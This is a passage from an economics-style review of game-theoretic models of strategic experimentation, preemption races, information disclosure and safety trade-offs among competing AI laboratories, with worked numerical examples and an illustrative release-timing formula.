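Honesty is easy to sustain in this game. A laboratory that has succeeded already knows that the arm is good, so it loses nothing by announcing its success. A laboratory that falsely announces a success persuades the other to experiment forever, whatever results the other gets, and so can no longer learn from the other's actions. This argument assumes that the listener would still believe the announcement if the announcer later stopped experimenting, which no successful laboratory would do. Renault and colleagues rule out such beliefs, which is why Alder could benefit from a bluff in their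 game.

If the laboratories report every result immediately, they free-ride as in the public case. Heidhues and colleagues show that the laboratories can do better by delaying honest reports. Take the first example again, but with a prior of 0.75. The formulas in the 2012 working version of their paper imply that each laboratory should run five trials in silence and then report honestly. A trial is worth running for its current income alone as long as the belief is at least one-third. A laboratory that knows only of its own failures still has a belief of 0.335 after five of them, so it is willing to run every trial. Once the two laboratories pool their ten failures, the belief falls to 0.078, just below the point at which the joint optimum requires both to stop.

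By staying silent, the laboratories therefore keep bad news from discouraging either of them too early. Heidhues and colleagues prove that silence can achieve the best plan in which both laboratories always act alike, if the prior is optimistic enough and each trial's chance of success is not too high. They left open what would happen without communication, which Renault and colleagues later analysed.

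### When one laboratory knows more

Dong's (2018) *Strategic Experimentation with Asymmetric Information* makes all trial results public but lets one player see a piece of evidence privately before the game begins. Suppose Alder has this evidence, which may be favourable or unfavourable, and Birch knows only that Alder has it. The model is otherwise the exponential one, in which the strict encouragement effect doesn't arise.

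As long as no trial succeeds, play goes through three phases. In the first, both laboratories experiment at full strength regardless of Alder's evidence. In the second, Alder may quit at a random moment if its evidence was unfavourable, so the longer it continues, the more confident Birch becomes that the evidence was favourable. In the third, Alder is certain to quit if its evidence was unfavourable and otherwise continues.

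Birch may put in more effort during the middle phase even though every trial is failing, because an Alder with unfavourable evidence is growing more pessimistic and will continue only if Birch produces information faster. In the earlier exponential example, a lone laboratory stops at a belief of 1/3 and two cooperating laboratories stop at 1/4. Between those cut-offs, Dong's formula has Birch put a share 1/q − 3 of its effort into trials, where q is Alder's belief if its evidence was unfavourable. The share rises from zero when q is 1/3 to a third when q is 0.30, and reaches all of Birch's effort when q is 1/4. Alder may therefore keep experimenting down to the cooperative cut-off, although it would have stopped at 1/3 if Birch had known that its evidence was unfavourable.

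Alder's persistence gives Birch hope, and Birch's rising effort gives Alder a reason to persist. Dong calls this "mutual encouragement". It requires Alder's evidence to be precise and favourable evidence to be fairly rare. If the evidence is precise enough, a planner who cared about the two laboratories' total payoff would hide it from Birch. In the 2016 version of the paper, Dong adds that Birch itself would decline to see the evidence even for free, because if it knew the evidence was unfavourable, it could not commit to the effort that keeps Alder going.

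### What a launch tells rivals

Rivals can see when an AI company launches a model or opens it to more users, but they usually see much less of the company's internal tests, abandoned versions and customers' private complaints. They may therefore take a launch as evidence that the tests went well.

A first launch is closer to Dong's model, because the company starts with private evidence from tests that its rivals may not know about. In the model of Renault and colleagues, each player sees every trial the other runs but not the outcome. That better describes a company deciding whether to expand a pilot when its rivals know about the pilot but have not seen the results.

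How much a rival should infer from a company's action depends on what the company would have done after a failure. Suppose Birch thinks Alder's pilot had a 30% chance of success, and Alder would certainly expand after a success. If Alder would never expand after a failure, an expansion proves that the pilot succeeded. If it would expand after half of all failures, the chance that the pilot succeeded rises only to 46%, and if it would always expand, the chance stays at 30%. Pressure to be first makes companies more willing to launch after disappointing tests, so a launch in a close race should be weaker evidence of success. A rival that overlooks this will be too optimistic about the technology.

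OpenAI, for instance, published a warning about Astra's hacking ability before launching the model. The launch alone did not show whether OpenAI had since found reassuring evidence or had accepted more risk, but rivals also had the warning as evidence.

Results also become more public after a release. OpenAI, for example, didn't have to infer Gemini 3's quality from its launch alone. Assuming that results are private is more realistic for things that public tests don't measure, such as whether a product is profitable or how often it nearly caused an accident.

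These models are mainly about how long players persist when their results are poor. They give a developer a reason to go ahead with a release that private tests would not justify, but they do not show that it would bring forward a release it was going to make anyway.

### Competitors and bystanders

In all three models, Alder benefits when Birch resumes its trials, because Birch can only add to what Alder knows. But a commercial rival can also take customers. In the bluffing example, Alder's gain of 0.93 exceeded its loss of 0.68 by about 0.24 (calculated before rounding). If drawing Birch back into the market would cost Alder more than 0.24 in expected sales, Alder would do better to stop. It might even prefer to conceal its discoveries and look unsuccessful.

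Competition also undermines honest communication. In Heidhues and colleagues' model, successful players tell the truth because they do not care what the others do next, but a company with a successful product does care if announcing it attracts competitors.

A developer may also persist with failing research for a reason unrelated to signalling. *Sharing Credit for Joint Research* (2023) finds that players put too much effort into failing projects if they would suffer from another player's discovery, because they fear that somebody else will make it. This motive is much closer to preemption, but an outsider could mistake it for a bluff, since in both cases a developer carries on despite poor results. A bluffing developer hopes its rivals will experiment more, whereas one that fears losing the race hopes they will give up.

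Renault and colleagues measure excessive experimentation against the players' joint payoff, and their model includes no harm to anyone else. In the example with four trials, suppose that each use of the agent also costs outsiders 0.2, a fifth of what it costs the laboratory, whether the agent is good or bad. The best number of failed trials then falls from three to two. The laboratories would run two if their results were public, but would still run four if their results were private.

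## Racing to be first and waiting to learn

In the bandit models, Alder lost nothing when Birch succeeded. If customers instead stay with whichever laboratory first sells a working invoice agent, Alder has a reason to sell one before Birch does. It may also have a reason to wait and learn from what happens to Birch.

### How a race unravels

*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) studies firms deciding when to adopt a new technology. Adoption gets cheaper over time, but the first firm to adopt has an advantage, and each firm sees immediately when another adopts.

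Suppose that leading is worth 2 + t to a firm that adopts in month t, up to a peak of 10 in month 8, and that following is worth 5. If Birch plans to adopt in month 8, Alder would do better to adopt just before then and get nearly 10 instead of 5. Birch would then want to adopt slightly before Alder. Each keeps moving earlier than the other until month 3, when leading is worth only 5. Neither wants to adopt before that, because following would be worth more than leading.

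Fudenberg and Tirole call this outcome "rent equalization". The leader gets 5 instead of 10, and the follower gains nothing from the leader's loss. Neither firm keeps the advantage of being first, but the size of that advantage determines how early the race ends.

The result does not extend to every race with more than two firms. Fudenberg and Tirole also find that two firms can wait and adopt together at a late date if the gain from preemption is small enough. In the example, suppose adopting together in month 8 were worth 11 to each firm. Neither could get that much by adopting first at any date, so neither would adopt earlier. Racing to month 3 would still be an equilibrium, so the outcome would depend on what each firm expected the other to do.

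### Rivals who work in secret

Companies usually know less about each other than this. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011), in *Preemption Games with Private Information*, suppose that two firms each improve an innovation in secret until one of them patents. Improvements of random size arrive at random times. A firm patents once its innovation is worth more than a threshold that falls as the race goes on.

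The threshold falls because a firm can see only that its rival has not patented yet. Early on, the rival probably has little to patent, so waiting for more improvements carries little risk. Later, the rival has probably built up something valuable, and it could patent after its next improvement.

Their equations give the threshold at the start and the level it eventually approaches. Suppose improvements arrive at rate ρ, their sizes are exponentially distributed with mean 1, the loser gets nothing, research is free and the discount rate is r. The starting threshold z solves rz = ρ(1 − ze^(−z)), since only an improvement larger than z could take a rival from nothing past the threshold. Eventually any improvement would take the rival past it, and the threshold approaches ρ/(r + ρ). With an average of one improvement a year and an annual discount rate of 0.2, a firm at first waits for an innovation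 worth 4.8 but eventually accepts one worth little more than 0.83.

Hopenhayn and Squintani show that if both firms could see each other's progress, the race would end no later than when the combined value of the two innovations passed twice the eventual threshold, or 1.67 in the example. Secrecy therefore delays disclosure. When each firm's payoff depends only on its own innovation, this delay makes the firms better off, because even with secrecy they patent earlier than they would if they shared the proceeds.

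A larger reward can lead firms to disclose later. Hopenhayn and Squintani find that stronger patent rights can delay patenting because they increase the value of future improvements as well as the value of what the firm already has. If research is costly enough compared with development, the value of waiting increases more than the value of patenting now.

### Ideas released too early

A release date also depends on how much a product improves with more work. *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2015) models two researchers in a race where whoever publishes second gets nothing. Each has a breakthrough at a random time, keeps it secret, and chooses how long to develop it before publishing.

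Let G(m) be the value of publishing first after maturing an idea for a time m. A little more time adds value at the rate G′(m), but the researcher loses everything if the rival publishes in the meantime, which happens at the hazard rate h. The best delay therefore satisfies

G′(m)/G(m) = h.

If breakthroughs arrive at a constant rate, both researchers choose the same delay in equilibrium and the hazard equals the breakthrough rate. Neither knows whether the other has had a breakthrough yet, which gives both some time to work. If both knew they had made the breakthrough at the same moment, the delay would fall to zero and neither would gain anything from the idea.

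Faster discovery lowers the quality of published work, while faster development raises it. If breakthroughs become more frequent, each researcher is more likely to be scooped and so publishes less mature work. If ideas gain more from each extra month, researchers have more reason to risk waiting. When two rivals differ in ability, the more capable one waits longer before publishing, whether the advantage lies in finding ideas or in developing them.

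Bobtcheff and colleagues give the example of Charles Darwin, who was torn between writing a full account of natural selection and publishing a short sketch. He chose the sketch in 1858, after Alfred Russel Wallace sent him a paper that seemed to pre-empt his own. Unlike Darwin, who was reacting to a rival's finished work, the researchers in the model hurry because of rival work that may not exist.

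*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) also models the decision to take up a project. It predicts that the most promising projects attract the most competitors and are therefore the most rushed. An inventor may prefer to keep a result secret rather than claim priority. In *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018), a firm that publishes the first stage of a project earns a reward but lets its rival start on the second. Firms publish a first-stage success if it comes early and conceal it if it comes late, hoping that the rival is about to give up.

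Fear of losing the lead can stop research altogether. Bai (2022), in *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption*, studies two players who cannot see each other's tests or decisions. If they start out fairly optimistic, there is an equilibrium in which each immediately chooses at random whether to go ahead or give up, without running any tests. This equilibrium exists even when tests are free, because a player might lose the lead in the time they take.

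### Waiting for somebody else to go first

If being first brings no reward, the problem is delay rather than haste. Chamley and Gale (1994), in *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*, study investors who affect each other only through information. Each may privately discover an opportunity to invest, which is a sign that conditions are good. Those who do can learn more by waiting to see who else invests.

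Ohio State University's lecture notes on the paper contain a simple version that suits the two laboratories. Suppose the market for invoice agents is equally likely to be good or bad. A private pilot has a 70% chance of going well in a good market and a 30% chance in a bad one. Launching costs 0.6 and brings in 1 in a good market and nothing in a bad one. If Alder's pilot goes well, Alder puts the probability of a good market at 70% and expects a profit of 0.1 from launching.

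Alder would like to know how Birch's pilot went. If it also went well, Alder's belief would rise to 84% and launching would be worth about 0.24. If it went badly, the belief would fall to 50% and launching would lose 0.1. There is a 58% chance that Birch's pilot went well. If Birch were certain to launch after a good pilot, Alder could wait one period and follow only if Birch had launched. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting would be worth 0.9 × 0.58 × 0.24, or about 0.13, so Alder would wait.

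But Birch reasons in the same way, and if both wait, neither learns anything. In equilibrium, each launches at once with a probability of 78% after a good pilot, which makes waiting worth exactly 0.1. Alder is then no better off than if it could not see Birch. The delay cancels everything the laboratories could have gained by learning from each other, much as racing cancelled the reward for being first. If both pilots went well, there is also about a 5% chance that both laboratories wait, in which case each takes the other's silence as bad news and neither ever launches.

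Chamley and Gale find that once a group is large enough, the rate of investment no longer depends on its size, and additional players only add to the number who wait. In a very large group, a quiet period ends in either a surge or a collapse in investment.

When each player hopes that another will move first, economists call the game a *war of attrition*. *Investment timing and learning externalities* (Décamps and Mariotti, 2004) analyses one between two firms that do not know each other's costs. Public bad news may arrive if the project is poor, so each firm learns by waiting even if its rival does nothing. It may learn more from the rival's experience. A laboratory in this position delays in the hope of free-riding, and perhaps also to find out whether its rival can launch more cheaply.

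A war of attrition can end abruptly. In Margaria (2020), *Learning and payoff externalities in an investment game*, moving second is an advantage in itself, and each player also learns privately. Once one player invests, the other follows immediately. Two launches on the same day might therefore look like the end of a race, even though each player had been waiting for the other to move.

Better opportunities to learn from a rival do not always make firms wait longer. *Impact of Bayesian Learning and Externalities on Strategic Investment* identifies cases in which faster learning by the follower brings the first investment forward, because each firm's investment also directly affects the other's profits. Kirpalani and Madsen (2023), in *Strategic investment evaluation*, model two firms that choose how fast to investigate a project and when to invest. Several equilibria exist, and in the one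 with the highest total payoff the two firms behave differently.

Whether firms race or wait depends partly on the cost of imitation. In *Innovation and imitation incentives in dynamic duopoly* (2014), Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel let the innovator and the imitator pay different costs to enter a growing market. The firms can race to enter first, or each can wait for the other in a war of attrition, which is more likely when demand is very uncertain. Their combined value is highest when neither wants to race or to delay. Cheap copying of AI systems could therefore discourage companies from going first, even though it lets rivals catch up sooner.

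### Does it help to publish failures?

If rivals had to publish their failed tests, each could avoid the other's mistakes. *Information disclosure in preemption races* (Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, 2025) finds that this benefit can disappear entirely when the rivals are racing to be first.

In one of their numerical cases, two firms are considering a project with a 50% chance of being good. Investing costs 0.7, and a good project pays 1 to the first firm that invests and nothing to the other. Each firm tests the project for free before investing. Only a bad project can fail these tests, which it does at a rate of 0.8 a year, so a single failure proves that the project is bad. The longer the firms go without a failure, the more confident they become. Investing breaks even when a firm believes the project has a 70% chance of being good.

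If all failures are public, each firm learns from both sets of tests. The belief reaches 70% after 0.53 years, and both try to invest at that moment. Waiting longer would make the investment profitable, but the rival would invest first.

If failures are secret, a firm cannot tell whether its rival is still testing or has seen a failure and quit. Being able to invest first is then partly a bad sign, because a rival is more likely to stay out of a bad project. Economists call this a *winner's curse*, and it leads each firm to gather more evidence of its own. Neither invests before 1.06 years have passed, and after that each chooses its date at random.

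Publishing failures therefore makes firms invest sooner, but it does not make investment safer. Whether or not failures are published, the first firm to invest believes there is exactly a 70% chance that the project is good, a bad project has a 43% chance of receiving investment, and both firms expect zero profit. Competing firms use all the extra information to invest sooner, whereas cooperating firms would use it to make better decisions, so more disclosure would always help them.

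The result holds only if the firms are equally open, the winner takes everything, and society values success and failure as the firms do. Suppose every investment in a bad project also harms outsiders by 1. Since the first investor has a 30% chance of being wrong, each investment now leaves society worse off by 0.3 on average. Bobtcheff and colleagues show that a cautious planner would then prefer failures to stay secret, because secrecy delays investment. The delay is the only benefit, since the chance of investing in a bad project stays at 43%.

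Disclosure also matters if one firm is more open than the other. Suppose Birch publishes every failure and Alder publishes none. Birch sees only its own tests and cannot consider investing before 1.06 years. Alder sees both sets of tests, and by then its belief is 84%. Without discounting, Alder's expected profit is 0.086 and Birch's is still zero. Total profit is highest when the firms differ this much, but the firm that publishes gets none of it, so neither would want to be the only one to publish.

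When the follower also earns something, a rule that makes both firms more open can raise or lower profits. Bobtcheff and colleagues find that the best level of disclosure rises as the follower's share grows, and they recommend softening winner-take-all competition before promoting transparency. Their argument is about profits, however, and a regulator might want failures published for other reasons, such as warning users.

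### An illustrative formula for the release date

A simple model with invented numbers combines these motives. Alder has a finished agent and is deciding how many more weeks, t, to test it. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

If Alder releases after t weeks, it expects to suffer harm of De^(−at) itself, where D is that harm without further testing and a is the rate at which testing reduces it. Birch releases at a constant hazard rate h. If Birch is first, Alder loses the first-mover premium L but gains information worth I. If Alder is first, its release prompts later disclosures by others that are worth E to Alder. V is the value to Alder of releasing first, excluding E and any harm.

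Once Birch has released, Alder has no more reason to hurry. Without discounting, it can go on testing until the remaining harm is negligible, so following is worth V − L + I. The chance that Birch has not released by week t is e^(−ht), and Alder's expected payoff is

U(t) = e^(−ht)[V + E − De^(−at)] + (1 − e^(−ht))(V − L + I).

Waiting a moment longer reduces the expected harm at the rate aDe^(−at). At the rate h, however, Birch releases and Alder gets the value of following instead of leading, a loss of L + E − I − De^(−at). Alder should release when the gain from waiting no longer exceeds the expected loss:

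aDe^(−at) = h[L + E − I − De^(−at)].

Rearranging gives the residual harm at release:

De^(−at) = h(L + E − I)/(a + h).

If D is already below this level, Alder releases at once. If L + E − I is zero or negative, following is at least as good as leading, and Alder waits for Birch however long that takes.

The table uses D = 200, L = 100 and a = 0.5 a week, so testing halves the harm about every ten days.

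| Hazard rate per week (h) | Value of learning from Birch (I) | Value of disclosures Alder prompts (E) | Alder releases after | Residual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 6.2 weeks | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.8 weeks | 50 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 0 | 4.6 weeks | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50 | 2.0 weeks | 75 |
| 0.5 | Above 100 | 0 | Only after Birch | Negligible |

The first two rows show pure preemption. When Alder's average wait for a Birch release falls from twenty weeks to two, Alder cuts its testing by more than half and accepts over five times as much harm. An increase in the hazard has the most effect when the hazard is low. Raising it from 0 to 0.05 adds 9 to the residual harm, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.55 adds only about 2. News that a rival exists may therefore matter more than news that a rival already close to release has moved a little closer.

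Only the ratio of a to h affects the residual harm, so a shorter testing period does not by itself show that a release is more dangerous. If better tools doubled the speed of testing but left Birch's hazard at 0.5, Alder would release a week earlier, after 1.8 weeks, but the residual harm would fall from 50 to 33. If the same tools also doubled Birch's hazard, Alder would release after 1.4 weeks and the residual harm would be 50, the same as without the tools.

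### Encouragement without a race

In the fourth row, Alder hurries because it would lose E if Birch released first. E therefore makes the prize for leading larger, which is not yet the encouragement effect in its strict sense. If Birch's release would prompt the same useful disclosures, Alder would receive them whoever released first, so they would add equally to E and I and cancel out.

To isolate the strict effect, set h to zero, so that Birch will never release first but may respond if Alder does. Without discounting, Alder would go on testing indefinitely, whatever E was, because the disclosures would be worth as much next year as today. Now suppose that Alder discounts later payoffs at a rate r. Waiting delays the whole gain from release, V + E − De^(−at), and Alder should release when

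De^(−at) = r(V + E)/(a + r).

A larger E now brings the release forward even though no rival is threatening to be first. With V = 300 and r = 0.01 a week, Alder releases after 7.1 weeks if E is zero and after 6.7 weeks if E is 50, and the residual harm rises from 5.9 to 6.9. As in the bandit models, Alder hurries because it wants others' information sooner.

The time saved is (1/a)ln(1 + E/V), or about two days in this example, and doesn't depend on the discount rate. The disclosures would have to be worth about 195, nearly two-thirds of V, to bring the release forward by a week. Encouragement is therefore weak here unless a developer expects to learn a lot from the responses to its release.

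With both discounting and a hazard, the rule becomes

De^(−at) = [r(V + E) + h(V + E − F)]/(a + h + r),

where F is the value of following if Birch releases at that moment. F is now slightly lower, because Alder's extra testing after a Birch release delays its income. With a hazard of 0.5 and no value from information, Alder releases after 2.4 weeks with a residual harm of 60, compared with 2.8 weeks and 50 without discounting.

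### The rival also chooses its date

The formula treats h as given, but Birch chooses its own release date and expects Alder to respond. A constant hazard makes sense if neither laboratory knows when the other's agent will be ready to test. Suppose E and I are zero, and each agent becomes ready at a random, secret time, at a rate of 0.5 a week. If both laboratories then test for 2.8 weeks, each faces a hazard of 0.5 by the time it is due to release, and neither wants to change its plan. This is the rule from *Researcher's Dilemma*, where G(t), the advantage of leading over following, equals L + E − I − De^(−at).

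If both laboratories know that both agents became ready today, neither would keep to the plan. Alder would know that Birch was due to release in 2.8 weeks and would release just before. Birch would anticipate this and release earlier still. As in Fudenberg and Tirole's race, the undercutting stops only when leading is worth no more than following. With E and I at zero, this happens after 1.4 weeks, when the residual harm equals the first-mover premium of 100. Full preemption does not bring the release forward to today, because a laboratory would rather come second than release an agent that dangerous to itself.

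At that point, both the leader and the follower get V − 100. If both had tested until the harm was negligible and chance had then decided which released first, each would have had an expected payoff of V − 50. The race therefore lowers their combined expected payoff by 100, which equals the harm the leader accepts to be first.

Information changes where the race ends. If learning from Birch is worth 60, the undercutting stops at a release date of 3.2 weeks, when the residual harm is 40. If Alder and Birch would each gain 50 from the disclosures that their own release prompted, the undercutting continues until the release date is 0.6 weeks, when the residual harm is 150.

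If learning is worth more than the premium, each laboratory waits for the other and the race becomes a war of attrition. Suppose I is 130, E is zero, V is 300, the discount rate is 0.01 a week, and both agents have been tested so much that little harm remains. Waiting costs Alder 3 a week in delayed income, and being second would gain it 30, so Alder is willing to wait only if its rival's hazard of release is at least 3/30, or 0.1 a week. In the symmetric equilibrium, each laboratory releases at that rate, and the first release comes after five weeks on average. If I rose to 160, the hazard would halve and the average wait would double. A low hazard here is due to how much the laboratories want to learn from each other, not to a lack of progress.

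### Harm that the developer does not count

D includes only the harm that Alder expects to bear, such as compensation, repairs and lost customers. Harm to other people therefore doesn't affect Alder's choice of release date, however large that harm is. If others bear three times as much harm as Alder, a release after 2.8 weeks that leaves Alder with a residual harm of 50 also exposes them to an expected harm of 150.

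If Alder had to pay for all of this, D would rise to 800. The formula then gives a total harm at release of 50, down from 200, and 5.5 weeks of testing. Liability would lengthen the testing but not remove the pressure to be first. If Birch's hazard fell to 0.05, a fully liable Alder would test for 9.0 weeks and release with a total harm of about 9.

The model also assumes that Birch's mistakes cannot hurt Alder. Formal models of AI races include the possibility of a shared catastrophe. Adding that possibility here would make following less safe, because Birch's release could hurt Alder however carefully Alder tested its own agent.

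## What formal models of AI races say about information and safety

In the release-timing formula, Birch's mistakes could not hurt Alder. Suppose instead that a serious failure at either laboratory would be a disaster for both, and that extra safety work slows a laboratory. Alder must then decide how much safety to give up for a better chance of winning, and its choice depends partly on what it knows about Birch.

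Most formal models of AI races study some version of this choice. Their players want to win and gain nothing from rivals' experiments, so the results apply to competition, not to the encouragement effect in its strict sense. Cutting safety to win resembles preemption, but preemption means acting earlier, and many of the models leave out the release date.

### When the best performer always wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability x, drawn uniformly from 0 to μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest x − s always wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that hits every team.

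A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the *enmity* between the teams. When e is 0, the teams do not mind who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for a team as a disaster.

The teams' choices depend on what they know. If no team knows any capability, even its own, all n teams choose a safety level of μ/(en). If each knows only its own capability, it chooses x/(en − e + 1), so more capable teams are more careful. If all capabilities are public, the leader chooses Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team. (Safety cannot go above 1 in any of these cases.)

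To see where Δ/e comes from, suppose enmity is 0.9 and Alder's capability is 0.18 higher than Birch's. Alder chooses a safety level of 0.2. To overtake it, Birch would have to cut its own safety to 0.02, giving it a 2% chance of a safe win. A safe win is worth 1 to Birch, so its expected payoff would be 0.02. Birch expects the same payoff from losing, because it has a 20% chance of getting 0.1 if Alder's AI is safe. If Alder were any more careful, Birch would overtake it. A team with a narrow lead can therefore take very few precautions without being overtaken.

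In a two-team model with enmity at 1 and μ at 2, the chance of disaster is zero if no team knows any capabilities, even its own. It rises to 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if all capabilities are public. Armstrong and colleagues, who built the model, conclude that information about capabilities can be a hazard. However, with enmity and μ both at 0.5, disaster is most likely when each team knows only its own capability. The chance is then 78%, compared with 67% if all capabilities are public and 50% if no team knows any.

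### When luck also matters

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the best performer always wins. Their players are two states racing to develop a dangerous military technology, which could be an AI system. As before, each has a capability x between 0 and μ, chooses a safety level s, and performs at k = x − s. Writing η for enmity and P for player i's chance of winning, player i's expected payoff against player j is

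s_i P + (1 − η)s_j(1 − P), where P = e^(mk_i) / [e^(mk_i) + e^(mk_j)].

The number m is the *decisiveness* of the race, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. If Alder outperforms Birch by 0.2, it wins 55% of the time when m is 1, 77% when m is 6 and 98% when m is 20. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the extreme case in which m is infinite.

Decisiveness is probably low when nobody knows which approach will work, and higher once that becomes clear. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb as an example in a 2023 manuscript. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists on all sides were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer of success, and secrecy and haste increased. The war had also intensified by then, so we can't tell from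 this example how much of the change was due to decisiveness.

If capabilities are public and the two laboratories are equal, the safety level is easy to derive. By cutting its safety by a small amount ε, Alder raises its chance of winning by mε/4. Winning instead of losing is worth ηs to it. The cut also makes Alder's own system less safe, which matters in the half of cases where Alder wins, so it costs ε/2. The two sides balance when

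s = 2/(mη),

or at full safety if this is more than 1. With an enmity of 0.9, equal rivals take no risk as long as m is below about 2.2. When m is 6, they choose a safety level of only 0.37.

The equilibrium for unequal rivals must be calculated numerically. The table gives the chance of disaster when capabilities are public and enmity is 0.9.

| Alder's lead in capability | m = 2 | m = 6 | Best performer always wins |
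|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 63% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 46% | 44% |
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 0% |

Public information therefore has two opposing effects when the race is decisive. If Alder and Birch learn they are close, each cuts safety sharply to get ahead. If they learn Alder is far ahead, Alder can be careful and still probably win, and Birch has little to gain from recklessness. When luck matters more, the danger of a close race disappears. The remaining 5% risk comes from the laggard, which still cuts some safety and occasionally wins.

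If each laboratory knows only its own capability, it cannot adjust to the gap. Its safety level is then

s(x) = ∫F(c)^η dc / F(x)^η,

with the integral running over all c up to x, and again no higher than 1. F(c) is the chance that a player with capability c would beat a randomly chosen rival if both were equally careful. Low-capability players cut the most safety, even if their rival turns out to be so far ahead or behind that the cut makes little difference.

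Luck matters most between close rivals. As decisiveness falls from a high level, luck soon decides close races and cutting safety does little to help win them, so rivals who know they are close become much more careful. A player who does not know its rival's capability has to allow for a wide capability gap, which a little luck would seldom overturn, so its behaviour changes more slowly. Public information therefore becomes the safer of the two settings when decisiveness is low enough.

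In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, the chance of disaster is about 44% for both public and private capabilities when m is 6. Public capabilities are safer when m is lower and more dangerous when it is higher, although under the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues the two risks are again equal, at 49%, when luck plays no part. With μ at 2 and no luck, the same formulas give 38% for public capabilities and 30% for private ones. The warning against letting rivals know each other's capabilities therefore applies only to some decisive races.

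Players who do not know even their own capability are always at least as safe as players who know only their own. When the other two information settings are equally risky, the chance of disaster for players without this knowledge is about 5%. This result has limited practical use because a laboratory can hardly avoid learning how good its own models are.

The 5% figure also depends on the assumption that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. If the loser's safety counts as much as the winner's, the figure rises to 48%. Each laboratory then benefits less from its own caution, because the other's recklessness can still cause a disaster. The second assumption is closer to commercial AI, where the company that finishes second usually releases its system too.

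Emery-Xu and colleagues also find both effects of information in the Cold War. In the late 1950s, the United States wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and built its own quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4, so more openness might have prevented that race. But information sped up the race in space, because the public launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957 showed the Americans that they had a close rival. These cases illustrate the model but do not test it, and they are better evidence about speed than about safety.

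The players in this model do not choose whether to disclose information. They know from the start which of the three settings they are in, and Emery-Xu and colleagues leave voluntary disclosure to future work. The model is some guide to how Alder would behave after learning how capable Birch is, but not to whether Alder would hurry because it expected to find out next month.

### The laggard and the most reckless player

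A laboratory that knows it is behind may keep competing. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), two states choose when to deploy a technology. In each period, each state can deploy it, deploy a weaker version that is less likely to cause a disaster, or wait to understand the technology better. Knowledge grows partly by chance, so the state that is behind may catch up.

If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too far behind to have much chance, it uses a risky version only if it catches up. A close race is then the more dangerous kind. But if enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it gambles on a risky version while it is still behind, and the danger falls if it catches up. Learning that a rival is some way behind is therefore reassuring only if the gap is wide or the rival does not much mind losing. (The race experiment *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development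 in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) does not test this model directly, because its players faced a private risk and not a shared disaster.)

Since these players choose when to deploy, they can preempt each other in the strict sense. A player may also deploy first to stop its rival from deploying something worse. Better safety research doesn't always help, because it can tempt a player to use a more powerful version it would otherwise have rejected. Stafford and colleagues find that this is less of a problem when enmity is high.

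Rivals may also differ in how much danger they will accept. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), each player i chooses a level x_i, which is higher the fewer restrictions it puts on its technology. A catastrophe occurs if the highest x exceeds an unknown threshold. Otherwise, player i wins with probability x_i^α / Σx_j^α, where α measures how strongly differences in x affect who wins. Each player's payoff is −1 in a catastrophe, 0 if it loses, and π, its own value of winning, if it wins.

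The danger depends only on the highest x, so any player with a lower x can raise it up to that level without adding to the danger. In any equilibrium where players don't randomise, they therefore all choose the same x, and the player with the largest π determines how low it can be.

Suppose two players can each choose any x up to 1. Levels up to 0.5 are safe, and above that the chance of catastrophe rises steadily, reaching 80% at 1. If winning is worth only 0.01 to each player, both can stay at 0.5 even when α is 20. If winning is worth 0.5 to one of them instead, the most cautious equilibrium at that α has a 40% chance of catastrophe. The more cautious player doesn't hold back, because that would only reduce its chance of winning. The chance of catastrophe in the most cautious equilibrium falls to 10% when α is 10 and to zero when α is 8 or less. Both players choosing 1 is also an equilibrium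 at any α, since a player can't make a reckless rival safer by being careful.

### More competitors, more danger?

In Polborn's model, a race is most dangerous with two rivals, as long as the most reckless player would lose more from a catastrophe than it would gain from winning. With more rivals, a slight increase in recklessness is less likely to change who wins.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach the opposite conclusion. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most intellectual work at least as well as people. When more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

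The two results differ because the models limit different things. In Polborn's model, loosening restrictions uses up no resources, so extra rivals only reduce what each player can gain from loosening them. In the later model, firms share a fixed pool of resources, and each new firm shifts more of that pool from safety to speed. The later model seems closer to an industry short of computing power, although new AI companies also bring in new money.

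Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size. In markets below that size, a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI, but in larger markets firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her university's public policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI more or less dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size.

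If a firm could credibly commit to going slower, its rivals would slow down too, but an announcement they didn't believe would not have the same effect. This gives companies a selfish reason to support common rules.

### Preemption when everybody pays for failure

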